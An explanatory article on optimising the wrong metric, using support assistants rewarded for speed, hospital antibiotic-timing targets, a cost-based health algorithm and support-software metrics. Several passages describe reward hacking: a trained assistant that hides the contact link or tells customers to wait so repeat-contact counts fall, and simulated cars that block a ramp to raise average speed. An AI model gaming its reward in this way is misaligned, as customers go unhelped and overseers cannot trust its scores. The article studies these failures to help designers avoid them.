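# Choosing the wrong thing to optimise: rewarding speed when the goal is quality, and how to find the mismatch before training

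## What it means to optimise the wrong dimension

Optimising the wrong dimension means judging or training a system by a number that measures a different property from the one its designer cares about. For example, the designer may want good work while the number measures how quickly the work ends. Kerr (1995) described the same mistake in management in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, observing that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those, or pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else. In AI research, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against relying on speed or token counts (tokens are the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), because both can improve without any gain in the skill under study.

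Suppose an AI support assistant handles customers' tickets, each of which records one problem. Its owner wants it to fix problems so that they stay fixed. Someone proposes scoring it by how many minutes it takes to close each ticket after it is opened. The figures in this example are invented.

| Ticket | Share of all tickets | Minutes to close | Problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 5 | 95% |
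| Hard, with full time | 30% | 30 | 60% |
| Hard, if rushed | the same 30% | 15 | 35% |

If the assistant rushes hard tickets instead of giving them their full time, the average time per ticket falls from 12.5 minutes to 8, and the share of problems it fixes falls from 84.5% to 77%. The proposed score improves by more than a third, but 75 more customers in every thousand are left with an unsolved problem.

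### From a number to a behaviour

The goal is what the designer wants to be true of the work, stated without naming any metric. A metric is a number that someone computes from records or outputs and uses to judge the work. It becomes a proxy when it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Time to closure is an attractive proxy because it is known as soon as the ticket closes, while it may take days to learn whether a fix worked. A ticket is closed when someone marks it finished, but the problem is resolved only if it is gone and stays gone. For this reason, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) tracked returning customers separately in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, their paper on training a support agent that now serves live customers.

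Using a metric as the reward in training changes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earned more reward, which is whatever number the process tries to increase. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as a ticket from opening to closing, and a policy is the way the model behaves across situations. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes learning as a loop of two steps, which are to estimate from experience how well a policy scores and then use the estimate to choose a new policy. A policy's score is its average total reward per episode. If the reward is minus one for every minute, the patient policy scores −12.5 and the hurried one −8, so training moves the model towards haste. The score doesn't depend on whether the customer's problem was solved, so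 training can push the model further, towards closing every ticket unread, which scores close to zero.

### The error, and a test for it

A wrong-dimension error is the choice of a metric that measures a different property from the one the goal is about. The choice is this kind of error if the score could improve while the work missed its goal, even if the metric measured its property perfectly and nobody gamed it by choosing actions for their effect on the score.

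A score can favour the wrong work even when it is measured accurately and nobody is gaming it. Suppose a company scores support workers on how many minutes they take to close a ticket, and two workers who don't know this are given the hard tickets. The one who sends the first plausible answer will score better than the one who takes more time, but more of the faster worker's customers will still have their problem.

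In American health care, models select patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex conditions. Many of these models use the cost of a patient's care to measure how much care the patient needs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that two patients with the same needs but different access to doctors have different bills. They cite an analysis of one such model in which only 18% of the selected patients were Black, although known disparities in health might lead one to expect the opposite pattern. Even if every bill were accurate and nobody gamed the measure, the model would still pass over sick people who had seen few doctors.

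In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) called this kind of error ontological. They distinguished it from rewards that put the wrong weights on the right things and from rewards that cover only part of the relevant domain. In one of their simulations, of a ramp joining a highway, they replaced commute time with average speed as the reward. Small models eased the car they controlled into the traffic. Larger models stopped it on the ramp, which raised average speed because the far more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down, but also lengthened the average commute. Three of the four ontological rewards in the study led to worse results on the true objective. The exception was an Atari game in which the reward favoured staying alive without shooting, and staying alive also happened to earn points. Four cases are few, but they show that this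 error does not always harm the true objective.

Some people call this error a category mistake, which is a loose use of the phrase when applied to metrics. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the phrase and made it famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), where he used it against the doctrine that mind and body are two separate kinds of thing. One of his examples is a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges and the library and then asks where the university is. Philosophers have yet to agree on a definition, but the stock examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* are sentences like "The number two is blue", which sound wrong in a way that a plain falsehood does not. "Fast tickets are good tickets" is not odd in that way, because it makes sense and is true of some tickets.

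### What the error is not

Sometimes a company measures the right property badly. Suppose it asks customers, a week after closing their support case, whether the problem has come back. Some will misremember, which adds random error. If satisfied customers reply more often than angry ones, the error is systematic, and the score will be too high however many replies come in. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this distinction from measurement theory to AI systems that grade other AI systems. Bias can also come from the choice of cases. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out that satisfaction scores usually rise if the AI hands hard cases and frustrated users to human staff and keeps the easy ones. The survey still measures the right property, because the score would match the goal if every customer answered truthfully.

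Noise in a metric can also do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. If the errors are normally distributed, pushing the metric up does little damage. But if very large errors are common enough (technically, if ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G), a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scores. Choosing the highest-scoring of a great many policies then mostly selects for large errors.

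A different fault arises when a measure that used to work stops working because people act on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this in 1975. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts how central banks chose monetary measures with a stable relationship to inflation and made them targets, after which the relationship broke down in most cases. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In support work, this is likely to happen to repeat contact, the number of customers who return about the same problem within a set period. While nothing depends on the count, a low one is a fair sign that problems are staying fixed. But an assistant trained to keep it low may learn to hide the contact link, or to tell people to wait until the period has run out. That is reward hacking,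 which means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this usually develops. Early in training a high score goes with real quality, but the link fails later, once optimisation has reached outputs unlike the ordinary ones. The test separates this case from a wrong-dimension error because repeat contact would be a fair sign again without the gaming.

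The two faults can occur together, as in the highway ramp example. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a reward as a proxy if it correlates with the true objective under some starting behaviour, and defines reward hacking as optimising that proxy and ending up worse on the true objective than the starting behaviour. Average speed tracks commute time among human drivers, so by this definition it is a reasonable proxy that training breaks. Pan and colleagues class average speed as a different property from commute time, and both descriptions hold. The same is true of handling time, the time spent working on a ticket. Easy tickets are quick and usually end in a fix, but spending less time on any given hard ticket lowers the chance of fixing it. The two faults need different remedies. Laidlaw and colleagues keep the trained policy close to its starting point, which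 limits how far a proxy can drift from the goal under optimisation but does not make handling time a measure of fixes.

A company may also give up some quality for speed on purpose. Suppose 100 tickets are waiting, in the invented mix above, and 800 minutes of working time remain in the day. If the assistant rushes the hard tickets, it gets through all 100 and fixes 77. If it gives them full time, it reaches 64 and fixes about 54. Rushing is a trade only if the manager considers quality as well as minutes, and a manager who has compared both results may well be right to order it. The goal is then to fix as many of today's problems as the day allows. A count of problems fixed today would pass the test against that goal. Minutes per ticket would still fail, because the assistant could get the best score by closing all 100 tickets unread.

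### The objection that every metric is a proxy

Thomas and Uminsky write, "Any metric is just a proxy for what you really care about." If they are right, a wrong-dimension error looks like a large case of ordinary imperfection, and the line between the two is arbitrary. Jacobs and Wallach give this objection some support, because they treat construct validity, the extent to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to, as always a matter of degree.

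Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give it a proof. They model an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities, of which the evaluation covers only some. Let *w* be the weight the designer puts on a quality, *r* the weight the evaluation puts on it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a covered quality had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, and an uncovered one only (1 − λ)*w*. The uncovered qualities never get more effort than the designer would have chosen, and they generally get less. No finite evaluation covers everything, so on this model some distortion is inevitable. (The model assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for another, which is often untrue: a careful diagnosis can save time as well.)

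The test is only whether the evaluation covers the goal's main property, and Wang and Huang's formula shows why this matters. If the score comes from a survey of whether problems were resolved, even a patchy one, fixing problems is a covered quality and keeps the λ*r* term. If the score is minutes to closing, fixing problems has only the (1 − λ)*w* term, which shrinks towards zero as training ties behaviour more closely to the score. Better measurement can therefore fix the survey, but a more accurate count of minutes still wouldn't measure whether problems were fixed.

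Some metrics, such as repeat contact, are borderline, though minutes to closing is clearly not one of them. Repeat contact can fall a little while problems remain, even if nobody games it, because some customers give up and never come back. Applying the test then means judging how many customers do this.

### When speed belongs in the goal

Speed almost always has some value, and it belongs in the goal when a late fix is a failure. A shop whose payment system is down loses sales every minute, and a customer who reports that a thief is emptying their account is helped little by a perfect answer tomorrow. In such cases the goal should include a deadline, for example that payments work again within the hour and keep working. Even then, speed is seldom the whole goal. Knox and colleagues list driving time as one attribute of a good drive, alongside collisions, obedience to the law, fuel and the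 passengers' experience.

A target that measures the right property can still distort behaviour when people are under pressure to meet it. In the 2000s, English hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments, where waiting clearly matters. Thomas and Uminsky report that some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff for the emergency room, and others kept patients queuing in ambulances. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients, 69% said they had been. The problem was Goodhart's law and some doubtful record-keeping, rather than a target that measured the wrong dimension.

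More often speed is a means to another goal. A designer may want to reward prompt replies, for example, because they keep a customer from giving up before the fix arrives. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show that even a small reward for the means can do harm. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state. To reach the real goal, which has a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state with a true reward of −1, and afterwards it returns to the long wait. If the designer's reward credits the intermediate state with just M/20, the agent gets more by staying there and collecting that amount at every step than by earning M once in a long while. Its true average reward is then −1, the worst possible. They prove the result only for this small example, but expect similar trouble wherever the end is rarely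 within reach and the means is easy to repeat. A bonus for each prompt reply fits that description, because an assistant could keep earning it for as long as the ticket stayed open.

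## How designers come to choose speed

Designers who score a job on speed when they want quality usually have sensible reasons. Completion times are already on record, often because a planning team has collected them for years. They are available as soon as a job ends, and they convert directly into money. The most persuasive reason, and the most misleading, is that in past data the fast jobs also tend to be the good ones.

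### The number that is already there

A support system records when each ticket opens and closes, so anyone can calculate the average minutes per ticket in a few seconds. These records don't show whether the fix worked. To find that out, someone has to decide what counts as fixed, then read the conversation or ask the customer.

In an essay first published in 1975, Kerr gives four causes of misdirected rewards. The first is a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to look for simple standards that they can count. Kerr thinks this may work in very predictable parts of an organisation, but that elsewhere the standard tends to replace the goal. The second cause is that some parts of a job are easier to see than others. The third is hypocrisy, where the people in charge privately like what they are getting, and the fourth is a concern for fairness or morality that overrides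 efficiency. The 1995 version's list of common follies includes companies that hope for total quality but reward staff for shipping on schedule, even with defects.

One of Kerr's examples is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, which missed most overpayments because customers who received too much rarely said so. The company also tracked the percentage of claims that staff paid within two days. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had. Writing to ask would have caught overpayments, but it would also have hurt the two-day figure. New employees soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!"

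Kerr chose these examples because they fit, so they can't show how common the mistake is. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and may be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. That works only if something besides the reward, such as pride in the work, motivates employees to pursue the second goal. Kerr accepts that some people do a good job without formal rewards, but calls the employer in such cases "only a fortunate bystander".

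Designers may also choose speed because they can measure it sooner than quality. Suppose a company counts a problem as fixed if the customer has not come back within a week, and its engineers release a new version of the assistant every Monday. They will know how many minutes each version takes on average by Monday evening, but they won't know how many problems it fixed until they have already replaced it. Speed is therefore the only one of the two measures they can use to guide the next version.

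### Minutes, money and staffing

Each minute of work costs money, in wages or computing. In the invented example from the previous section, 1,000 tickets take about 208 hours if the assistant gives hard tickets their full time, and about 133 hours if it rushes them. The 75 hours saved appear in the budget, but the 75 additional customers whose problems remain unsolved don't, at least until they return or leave. The company saves one hour of work for each additional failure, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a failure costs. If each of those customers came back once and got a full 30 minutes, the company would lose half the saving.

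Planners also use handling time to decide how many people a support centre needs. They multiply the number of tickets they expect by the average minutes per ticket. In the invented mix, 1,000 tickets a day take 208 hours of work, or at least 26 eight-hour shifts. Minutes per ticket is the right metric for this job, because the planner's goal is to have enough staff for the workload. It becomes a problem when somebody uses it to judge how good the work is. By then people have used it for years and trust it, but they trust it because it predicts workload well.

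### Why fast tickets look like good ones

A careful designer might check the log before adopting speed as a metric. Suppose the assistant in the invented example has given every ticket its full time. The log then shows that it fixed 95% of the problems it closed in 5 minutes and only 60% of those it closed in 30. The correlation between minutes and fixes is −0.44, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. With each extra minute, the share fixed falls by 1.4 percentage points.

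If the designer takes that slope as a guide to what rushing would do, the forecast is badly wrong:

| Invented example | Full time | Rushed, as the log predicts | Rushed, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per ticket | 12.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hard problems fixed | 60% | 81% | 35% |
| All problems fixed | 84.5% | 90.8% | 77% |

Average time falls by 36% either way. The designer expects quality to rise by about 6 points, and it falls by 7.5.

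The forecast fails because a ticket's difficulty affects both the time and the outcome recorded in the log. A forgotten password is quick to fix and usually ends well because little can go wrong. An intermittent fault in someone's payments takes longer, and the assistant fails to fix it more often. Comparing 5-minute tickets with 30-minute ones therefore compares different problems, but the designer needs to know how the outcome of the same problem would change if the assistant spent less time on it. Statisticians call a common cause like difficulty a confounder.

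The usual remedy is to compare tickets of similar difficulty, but that would not help here. Every hard ticket in the log took 30 minutes, so someone would have to rush some hard tickets to learn that only 35% of rushed ones end in a fix.

Once the assistant starts rushing, quick tickets still end in a fix 95% of the time, but slow ones now do so only 35% of the time. This strengthens the correlation from −0.44 to −0.65, so a manager who checked the metric again after the change would be reassured to find that speed predicted success better than before.

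Doctors treating pneumonia face a similar puzzle. Miller, summarising research for the American Academy of Family Physicians, noted that patients tend to get antibiotics later if they are older, are confused or have no fever. Doctors also use age and confusion to judge how severe a case is, so late treatment could go with worse outcomes even if the wait itself did no harm. The bias can also make speed look less useful than it is. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* reports that the sickest patients seemed to get treatment fastest, because their illness was unmistakable.

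### What paying for one task does to the other

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine what happens when someone pays for the part of a job that is easy to measure. They begin by asking why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can severely disrupt a household. Commercial building contracts often include one.

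In their model, a contractor divides attention between care and finishing on time. Care covers courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, and nobody can measure it. The homeowner can measure timeliness, though perhaps imperfectly. The contractor's pay is a fixed sum plus α times the measured timeliness.

1. With no bonus (α = 0), the contractor still does a certain amount of work, because some work is pleasant. An hour spent on care and an hour spent on the schedule bring the same pay, so the contractor is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.
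2. With any bonus at all (α > 0), an hour on the schedule earns money and an hour on care earns nothing. Both are equally tiring, so the contractor moves every hour to the schedule.
3. A job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner, however punctual it is.
4. A penalty for punctuality (α < 0) doesn't help either. The contractor then ignores the schedule and works less overall.

The best contract therefore pays a fixed sum, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. A small bonus shifts the contractor's attention as much as a large one, because the contractor otherwise has no preference about how to divide it.

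So stark a result needs strong assumptions. Effort must move freely between the tasks, care must be entirely unmeasurable, a job without care must be worthless, and the contractor must be willing to do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a version in which effort moves less freely. A teacher works on basic skills, which a test measures, and on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The best reward for test scores is

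α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises with more work on the same task, and C₁₂ describes how work on one task affects the cost of the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. The numerator is what the school gains on the tested subject minus what it loses on the untested one. If thinking is worth twice as much as basic skills and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the gain and loss cancel and the best reward is zero. If the loss is larger than the gain, the best reward is negative, even with a perfectly accurate test. The denominator reduces the reward as the test gets noisier (σ₁²) or the teacher more averse to risk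 (r).

How strongly the school should reward test scores depends on the sign of C₁₂, which is negative if work on one task makes the other easier. In that case the school should reward scores more strongly than it otherwise would. Both signs occur in support work, where an assistant can save time by finding the right help page sooner and fixing the problem, or by skipping the diagnosis and leaving the problem unfixed.

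Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that real firms behave as their theory predicts. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. According to the theory, such a bonus could lead a salaried manager to chase sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value. This evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention another possible reason why homeowners' building contracts rarely include deadline clauses, which is that homeowners change their plans so often that the clause would soon be void.

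The fixed wage doesn't carry over to training an AI system, because reinforcement learning can't learn anything if every episode earns the same reward. Two other remedies in the paper do carry over. A buyer who can check quality may safely pay for speed as well, which is how Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the commercial building contracts. An employer can also split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A support company might reward speed in the assistant that resets passwords but not in the one that investigates payment faults.

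### The four-hour antibiotic rule

American hospitals provide a well-studied case of a time target. In 2004 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, cut the time hospitals had to give pneumonia patients their first antibiotic from eight hours to four, a change that NEJM Clinician called inexplicable. Each hospital's score, which became public, was the percentage of patients discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia who had received an antibiotic within four hours of arriving.

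That definition leaves out patients who turn out not to have pneumonia. A doctor who gives antibiotics to a breathless patient in the first hour doesn't yet know whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure. If it is pneumonia, the early dose raises the hospital's score. An unnecessary dose given to a patient with heart failure doesn't lower the score, because that patient isn't counted. The safest way to get a high score is therefore to treat everyone who might have pneumonia.

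In *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007) looked for this effect in 518 patients admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia. They compared the first half of 2003, before national guidelines recommended the four-hour limit, with the first half of 2005.

| Patients admitted as pneumonia cases | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
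| Antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| No abnormality on the chest X-ray | 20.6% | 28.5% |
| Final diagnosis was pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Average number of antibiotics per patient | 1.39 | 1.66 |

Performance on the target improved by 12 points, while the share of correct diagnoses fell by 17 points. Kanwar and colleagues found no significant difference in how ill the patients were or in how many died.

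Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, compared patients admitted before and after the time limit for giving antibiotics dropped from eight hours to four, 548 in all. The odds that a patient admitted with a diagnosis of pneumonia met the standard criteria for it fell by 39%. The average wait for antibiotics was already well under four hours, and it fell only from 167 minutes to 158. In this case, the pressure seems to have made diagnosis less accurate while barely speeding up treatment.

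Both studies compare two periods without a control group, and neither study's results can be generalised to the whole country. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) found little sign of harm in a national survey of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms between 2001 and 2005. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of these visits before public reporting and 11% after it, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after. Neither difference was statistically significant.

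The survey didn't record whether the diagnoses were right, so it could have missed a change in accuracy. But the overall rate of diagnosis held steady, so any extra false diagnoses would have to have been offset by an equal number of missed ones. The survey also didn't show which hospitals had payments that depended on the score. The paper cites a separate study of hospitals in a pay-for-performance scheme, where those with better timing scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma and chronic lung disease. Together, the studies make a large nationwide rise in false diagnoses unlikely, but it remains quite plausible that the rule did harm in particular hospitals, perhaps more where payment depended on it.

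*When quality measures go bad*, a medical blog post (nst, 2011), cites a nationwide study by Quattromani, Powell and colleagues that found no association between hospitals' timing scores and inpatient deaths.

In April 2007 the National Quality Forum, which endorses health-care measures, stopped endorsing the four-hour limit and endorsed a six-hour limit instead. *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set* (Poyer, 2008), a Medicare memo, cites "unintended consequences" and new clinical guidelines as reasons. But Medicare had written the four-hour limit into its payment rules and could not drop it until 21 months later, starting with patients discharged in January 2009. Medicare's 2012 rule then removed the six-hour version too, according to Quality Reporting Center's *IQR Program Rule History*.

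A post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog traces part of the failure to the original research, which studied patients already diagnosed with pneumonia. The rule applied the results to people who had just arrived at the hospital. HMS (2025), a later quality programme for Michigan hospitals, avoids some of this. Its three-hour target covered a much narrower group: patients in septic shock (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Separately, it took points from hospitals that gave antibiotics in too many questionable cases of pneumonia, so a hospital that treats everyone to be safe now risks losing points.

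Removing the time limit didn't solve the underlying problem, which probably had other causes as well. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (2024) identified 2,079 patients wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia, 87.6% of whom received a full course of antibiotics.

### Health-care cost in place of need

The other medical case is the use of cost to choose patients for extra help, which the previous section described. Cost is a tempting measure for much the same reasons as time. Illness is hard to summarise in one number, but every patient's bills are already in a database, and sick people usually cost more.

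*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients and scored them by their predicted future costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients' care, they received the same scores as White patients who were considerably healthier and had fewer signs of uncontrolled illness. The paper estimates that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

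A designer who compared cost with illness across all patients would have found a reassuring correlation, like the one between speed and fixes in the support log. The correlation between cost and illness held on average but not for a group whose access to care differed.

Obermeyer's team worked with the algorithm's maker on an experimental version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. This shows that a better target was available, but not which version hospitals went on to use.

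### The case for measuring speed

Delay can itself cause harm. *Biomarkers in Pneumonia* cites evidence that patients who wait more than four hours for antibiotics after admission are more likely to die. *Pay for performance for antibiotic timing in pneumonia* (2006) reports that early treatment is associated with better outcomes even after adjusting for how ill the patients were, but warns that rushing some patients may delay care for others. These associations are prone to confounding, and the evidence for any particular time limit is thin, but few doctors would argue that waiting is harmless.

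Speed scores can also pick up something real about an organisation. In the national survey, patients at the fifth of hospitals with the best antibiotic timing waited an average of 38 minutes to see a doctor, against 66 minutes at the worst fifth. The gap was about the same for patients with no respiratory symptoms, so the better hospitals don't seem to have been pushing likely pneumonia cases to the front. They were simply quicker with everyone. (Waiting times, diagnoses and prescriptions together explained only 4% of the variation in scores, however, so a high score was weak evidence of short waits.)

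The practical argument for speed is that a slow, noisy measure of quality may arrive too late to be useful. Suppose the company in the invented example wants to tell its patient assistant from its hurried one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 60 tickets from each assistant if it compares average minutes, and about 430 from each if it compares the share of problems fixed. The second number rises to more than 2,000 if only one customer in five answers the follow-up question. If a software fault gets the assistant stuck in a loop, the company can see the problem in minutes per ticket the same afternoon, while the survey may take weeks. This is a good reason to monitor how long tickets take, but a weaker reason to reward the assistant for speed.

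In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, if effort on one task doesn't make the other harder, the best reward for each depends only on that task's own value, difficulty and measurement noise. The designer should then reward speed strongly if the timer is precise and quality weakly if the survey is noisy, which supports the defenders of speed. But if the tasks compete for the same effort, the designer should reward speed less the harder quality is to measure. They compete on the hard tickets in the invented example, where saving 15 minutes on each one lowers its chance of a fix by 25 percentage points, so a poor survey is a reason to put less weight on the timer.

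## What customer-support numbers measure

Support software usually comes with ready-made metrics, so most teams pick one instead of designing their own. The names of these metrics can be misleading. For example, a "resolution" may mean only that the customer left without complaining, and an average wait may leave out the people who gave up waiting.

The table shows the event that each common number measures. The definitions of automation, deflection and the two kinds of resolution follow *Reporting metrics & attributes*, the documentation for Fin, an AI support agent that the software company Intercom sells to businesses. Other suppliers may define these terms slightly differently.

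| Metric | Event behind it | What it measures | How it can improve while customers get less help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response time | The customer's first message gets a reply | Speed of the first reply | An automatic "we're looking into it" goes out at once, and the answer comes no sooner |
| Average speed of answer | A caller on hold reaches a person | Time on hold | Callers give up or get a busy message, and drop out of the average |
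| Handling time | Someone works on a ticket or call | Time spent, and so cost | The worker skips the diagnosis |
| Closure rate | Someone marks a ticket finished | Paperwork completed | The worker closes tickets unread |
| Automation rate | The AI resolves a conversation without staff, as a share of all conversations | Work taken off staff | Customers who can't find a way to reach a person give up, and count as resolved |
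| Deflection rate | A conversation ends without reaching staff, even if the customer left unhappy | Staff time saved | More customers leave unhappy |
| Assumed resolution | The customer leaves after an answer without objecting or asking for a person | Absence of complaint | Wrong answers become more convincing |
| Confirmed resolution | The customer replies to the last answer with something positive | The customer's impression at that moment | The assistant asks "did that help?" before the customer has tried the fix |
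| First-contact resolution | The customer reports, often in a survey, that one contact solved the problem | Fixes, as customers see them | Fewer of the customers with unsolved problems get the survey |
| Repeat contact | The same customer returns about the same problem within a set period | Failed fixes | Customers give up, or come back after the period ends |
| Satisfaction score | A customer gives a good rating, as a share of all ratings | How customers feel about the service | The assistant hands its hard cases to staff, or gives pleasant answers that are wrong |

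Most of these numbers are useful for some goal. Planners need handling time, and finance departments have good reason to track deflection. But only first-contact resolution and repeat contact directly measure whether problems get fixed. Satisfaction is related but separate, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the company later has to reverse, or resent a correct refusal.

The choice of measure decides which of the two assistants in the invented example looks better. Both close every ticket, so they tie on closure rate at 100%. The hurried assistant is faster, with a handling time of 8 minutes against 12.5. Suppose that 60% of customers with an unsolved problem come back within a week, and nobody else does. Repeat contact is then 9.3% for the patient assistant and 13.8% for the hurried one. This ranks them correctly, but both figures leave out the 40% of customers with unsolved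 problems who don't come back within the week.

### When a conversation counts as resolved

Intercom counts a conversation as resolved in two cases, both of which require Fin to have given at least one answer. The resolution is confirmed if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for a person or objecting to the answer. Counting only confirmed resolutions would miss the many people who close the window once their problem is solved. But assumed resolutions can also include people who gave up or who believed an answer that turns out to be wrong.

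How much this matters depends on how many failures are silent. Suppose, in the invented example, that every customer with a solved problem leaves content, and that half of those with an unsolved problem leave without saying so. The patient assistant then has a resolution rate of 92.3%, though it fixed 84.5% of problems, and the hurried one has a rate of 88.5%, though it fixed 77%. Both rates are too high and the gap between them has halved, but the order is still right. Now suppose the hurried assistant sounds more confident, so that 70% of its failures are silent. Its rate rises to 93.1%, above the patient assistant's, although it still fixes only 77% of problems.

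A customer's confirmation that the problem is resolved is better evidence, but the customer may give it before trying the advice. For example, someone told that a payment will go through tomorrow may say thanks before finding out whether it does.

Intercom also reports a recontact rate, which can reveal some silent failures. It is the share of new conversations that come from customers who had another conversation resolved in the previous 24, 48 or 72 hours. This is a looser measure than repeat contact because the customer need not be returning about the same problem, so a happy customer with a second question counts. Even the 72-hour version misses a payment fault that reappears after four days.

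Deflection rate doesn't measure whether customers' problems were fixed. Fin defines it to include resolved conversations, customers who left before getting an answer, and customers who reacted badly to the last answer and then left. Customers who gave up on an assistant that never replied would therefore count as deflected.

### A higher rate from the same conversations

A resolution rate also depends on which conversations are in the denominator. In the summer of 2026, Intercom changed the denominator of Fin's resolution rate. The old rate divided Fin's resolutions by the number of conversations in which Fin was active. The new one leaves out those in which Fin never had the chance to answer, for example because a company's rules send that topic straight to staff or because the customer typed only "Hi".

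Fin's notice of the change gives the example of an imaginary company with 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin was active in 750 of them, had the chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250.

| Rate | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Involvement (involved ÷ all conversations) | 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75% | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50% |
| Resolution (resolved ÷ involved) | 250 ÷ 750 = 33% | 250 ÷ 500 = 50% |
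| Automation (resolved ÷ all conversations) | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% | 250 ÷ 1,000 = 25% |

The resolution rate rises by half, even though every customer has had the same conversation and result as before. The automation rate doesn't change because it is the product of the other two rates, whose changes cancel out.

The new definition is arguably a fairer way to judge Fin, since questions it wasn't allowed to answer no longer count against it. Intercom published its reasons for the change, let customers switch between the two versions for about a month, and kept charging by the number of outcomes, which the change didn't affect. But a manager who compares a spring figure with an autumn one could mistake the effect of the new definition for an improvement in the assistant.

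The new rate is also easier to move by changing which conversations Fin may answer. If the company in the invented example lets its patient assistant handle everything, the assistant fixes 84.5% of the problems it attempts. If the company then sends every hard ticket to staff, the assistant attempts only easy ones and fixes 95% of them, even though it has not improved. The share of all tickets that it fixes drops from 84.5% to 66.5%. Customers may well be better off, if the staff fix more of the hard problems than the assistant did, but neither rate measures this. To find out, someone would have to follow the hard tickets to the end, whoever handled them.

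### The Social Security phone line

The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, received about 94 million calls on its national phone line in the year to September 2025. Its strategic plan aimed to improve callers' experience by reducing the average speed of answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the published figures and asked for an audit. The agency's Office of the Inspector General recalculated them from the phone system's data in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

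The auditors found that the published metrics were accurate and that service had improved. The average speed of answer fell from about 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 in September. The line served 68 million callers over the year, 65% more than the year before. The auditors credited staffing changes and a new phone system that could hold more calls and automate more answers.

The 7-minute average leaves out the time some callers spend waiting for a callback. A caller who faces an estimated wait of more than five minutes can ask for one. If the caller accepts the first offer, the agency records a wait of zero, on the grounds that the caller is no longer actively holding. The time until the agency calls back goes into a separate average.

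| Social Security phone line | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 min | 30 min | 7 min |
| Average hold for callers who declined a callback | 51 min | 100 min | 19 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 152 min | 62 min |
| Calls abandoned in the queue | 1.6 million | 3.4 million | 0.9 million |

In September, callers who stayed on the line held for 19 minutes on average, and those who took a callback waited 62 minutes. The published average is lower than either because it counts each callback wait as zero.

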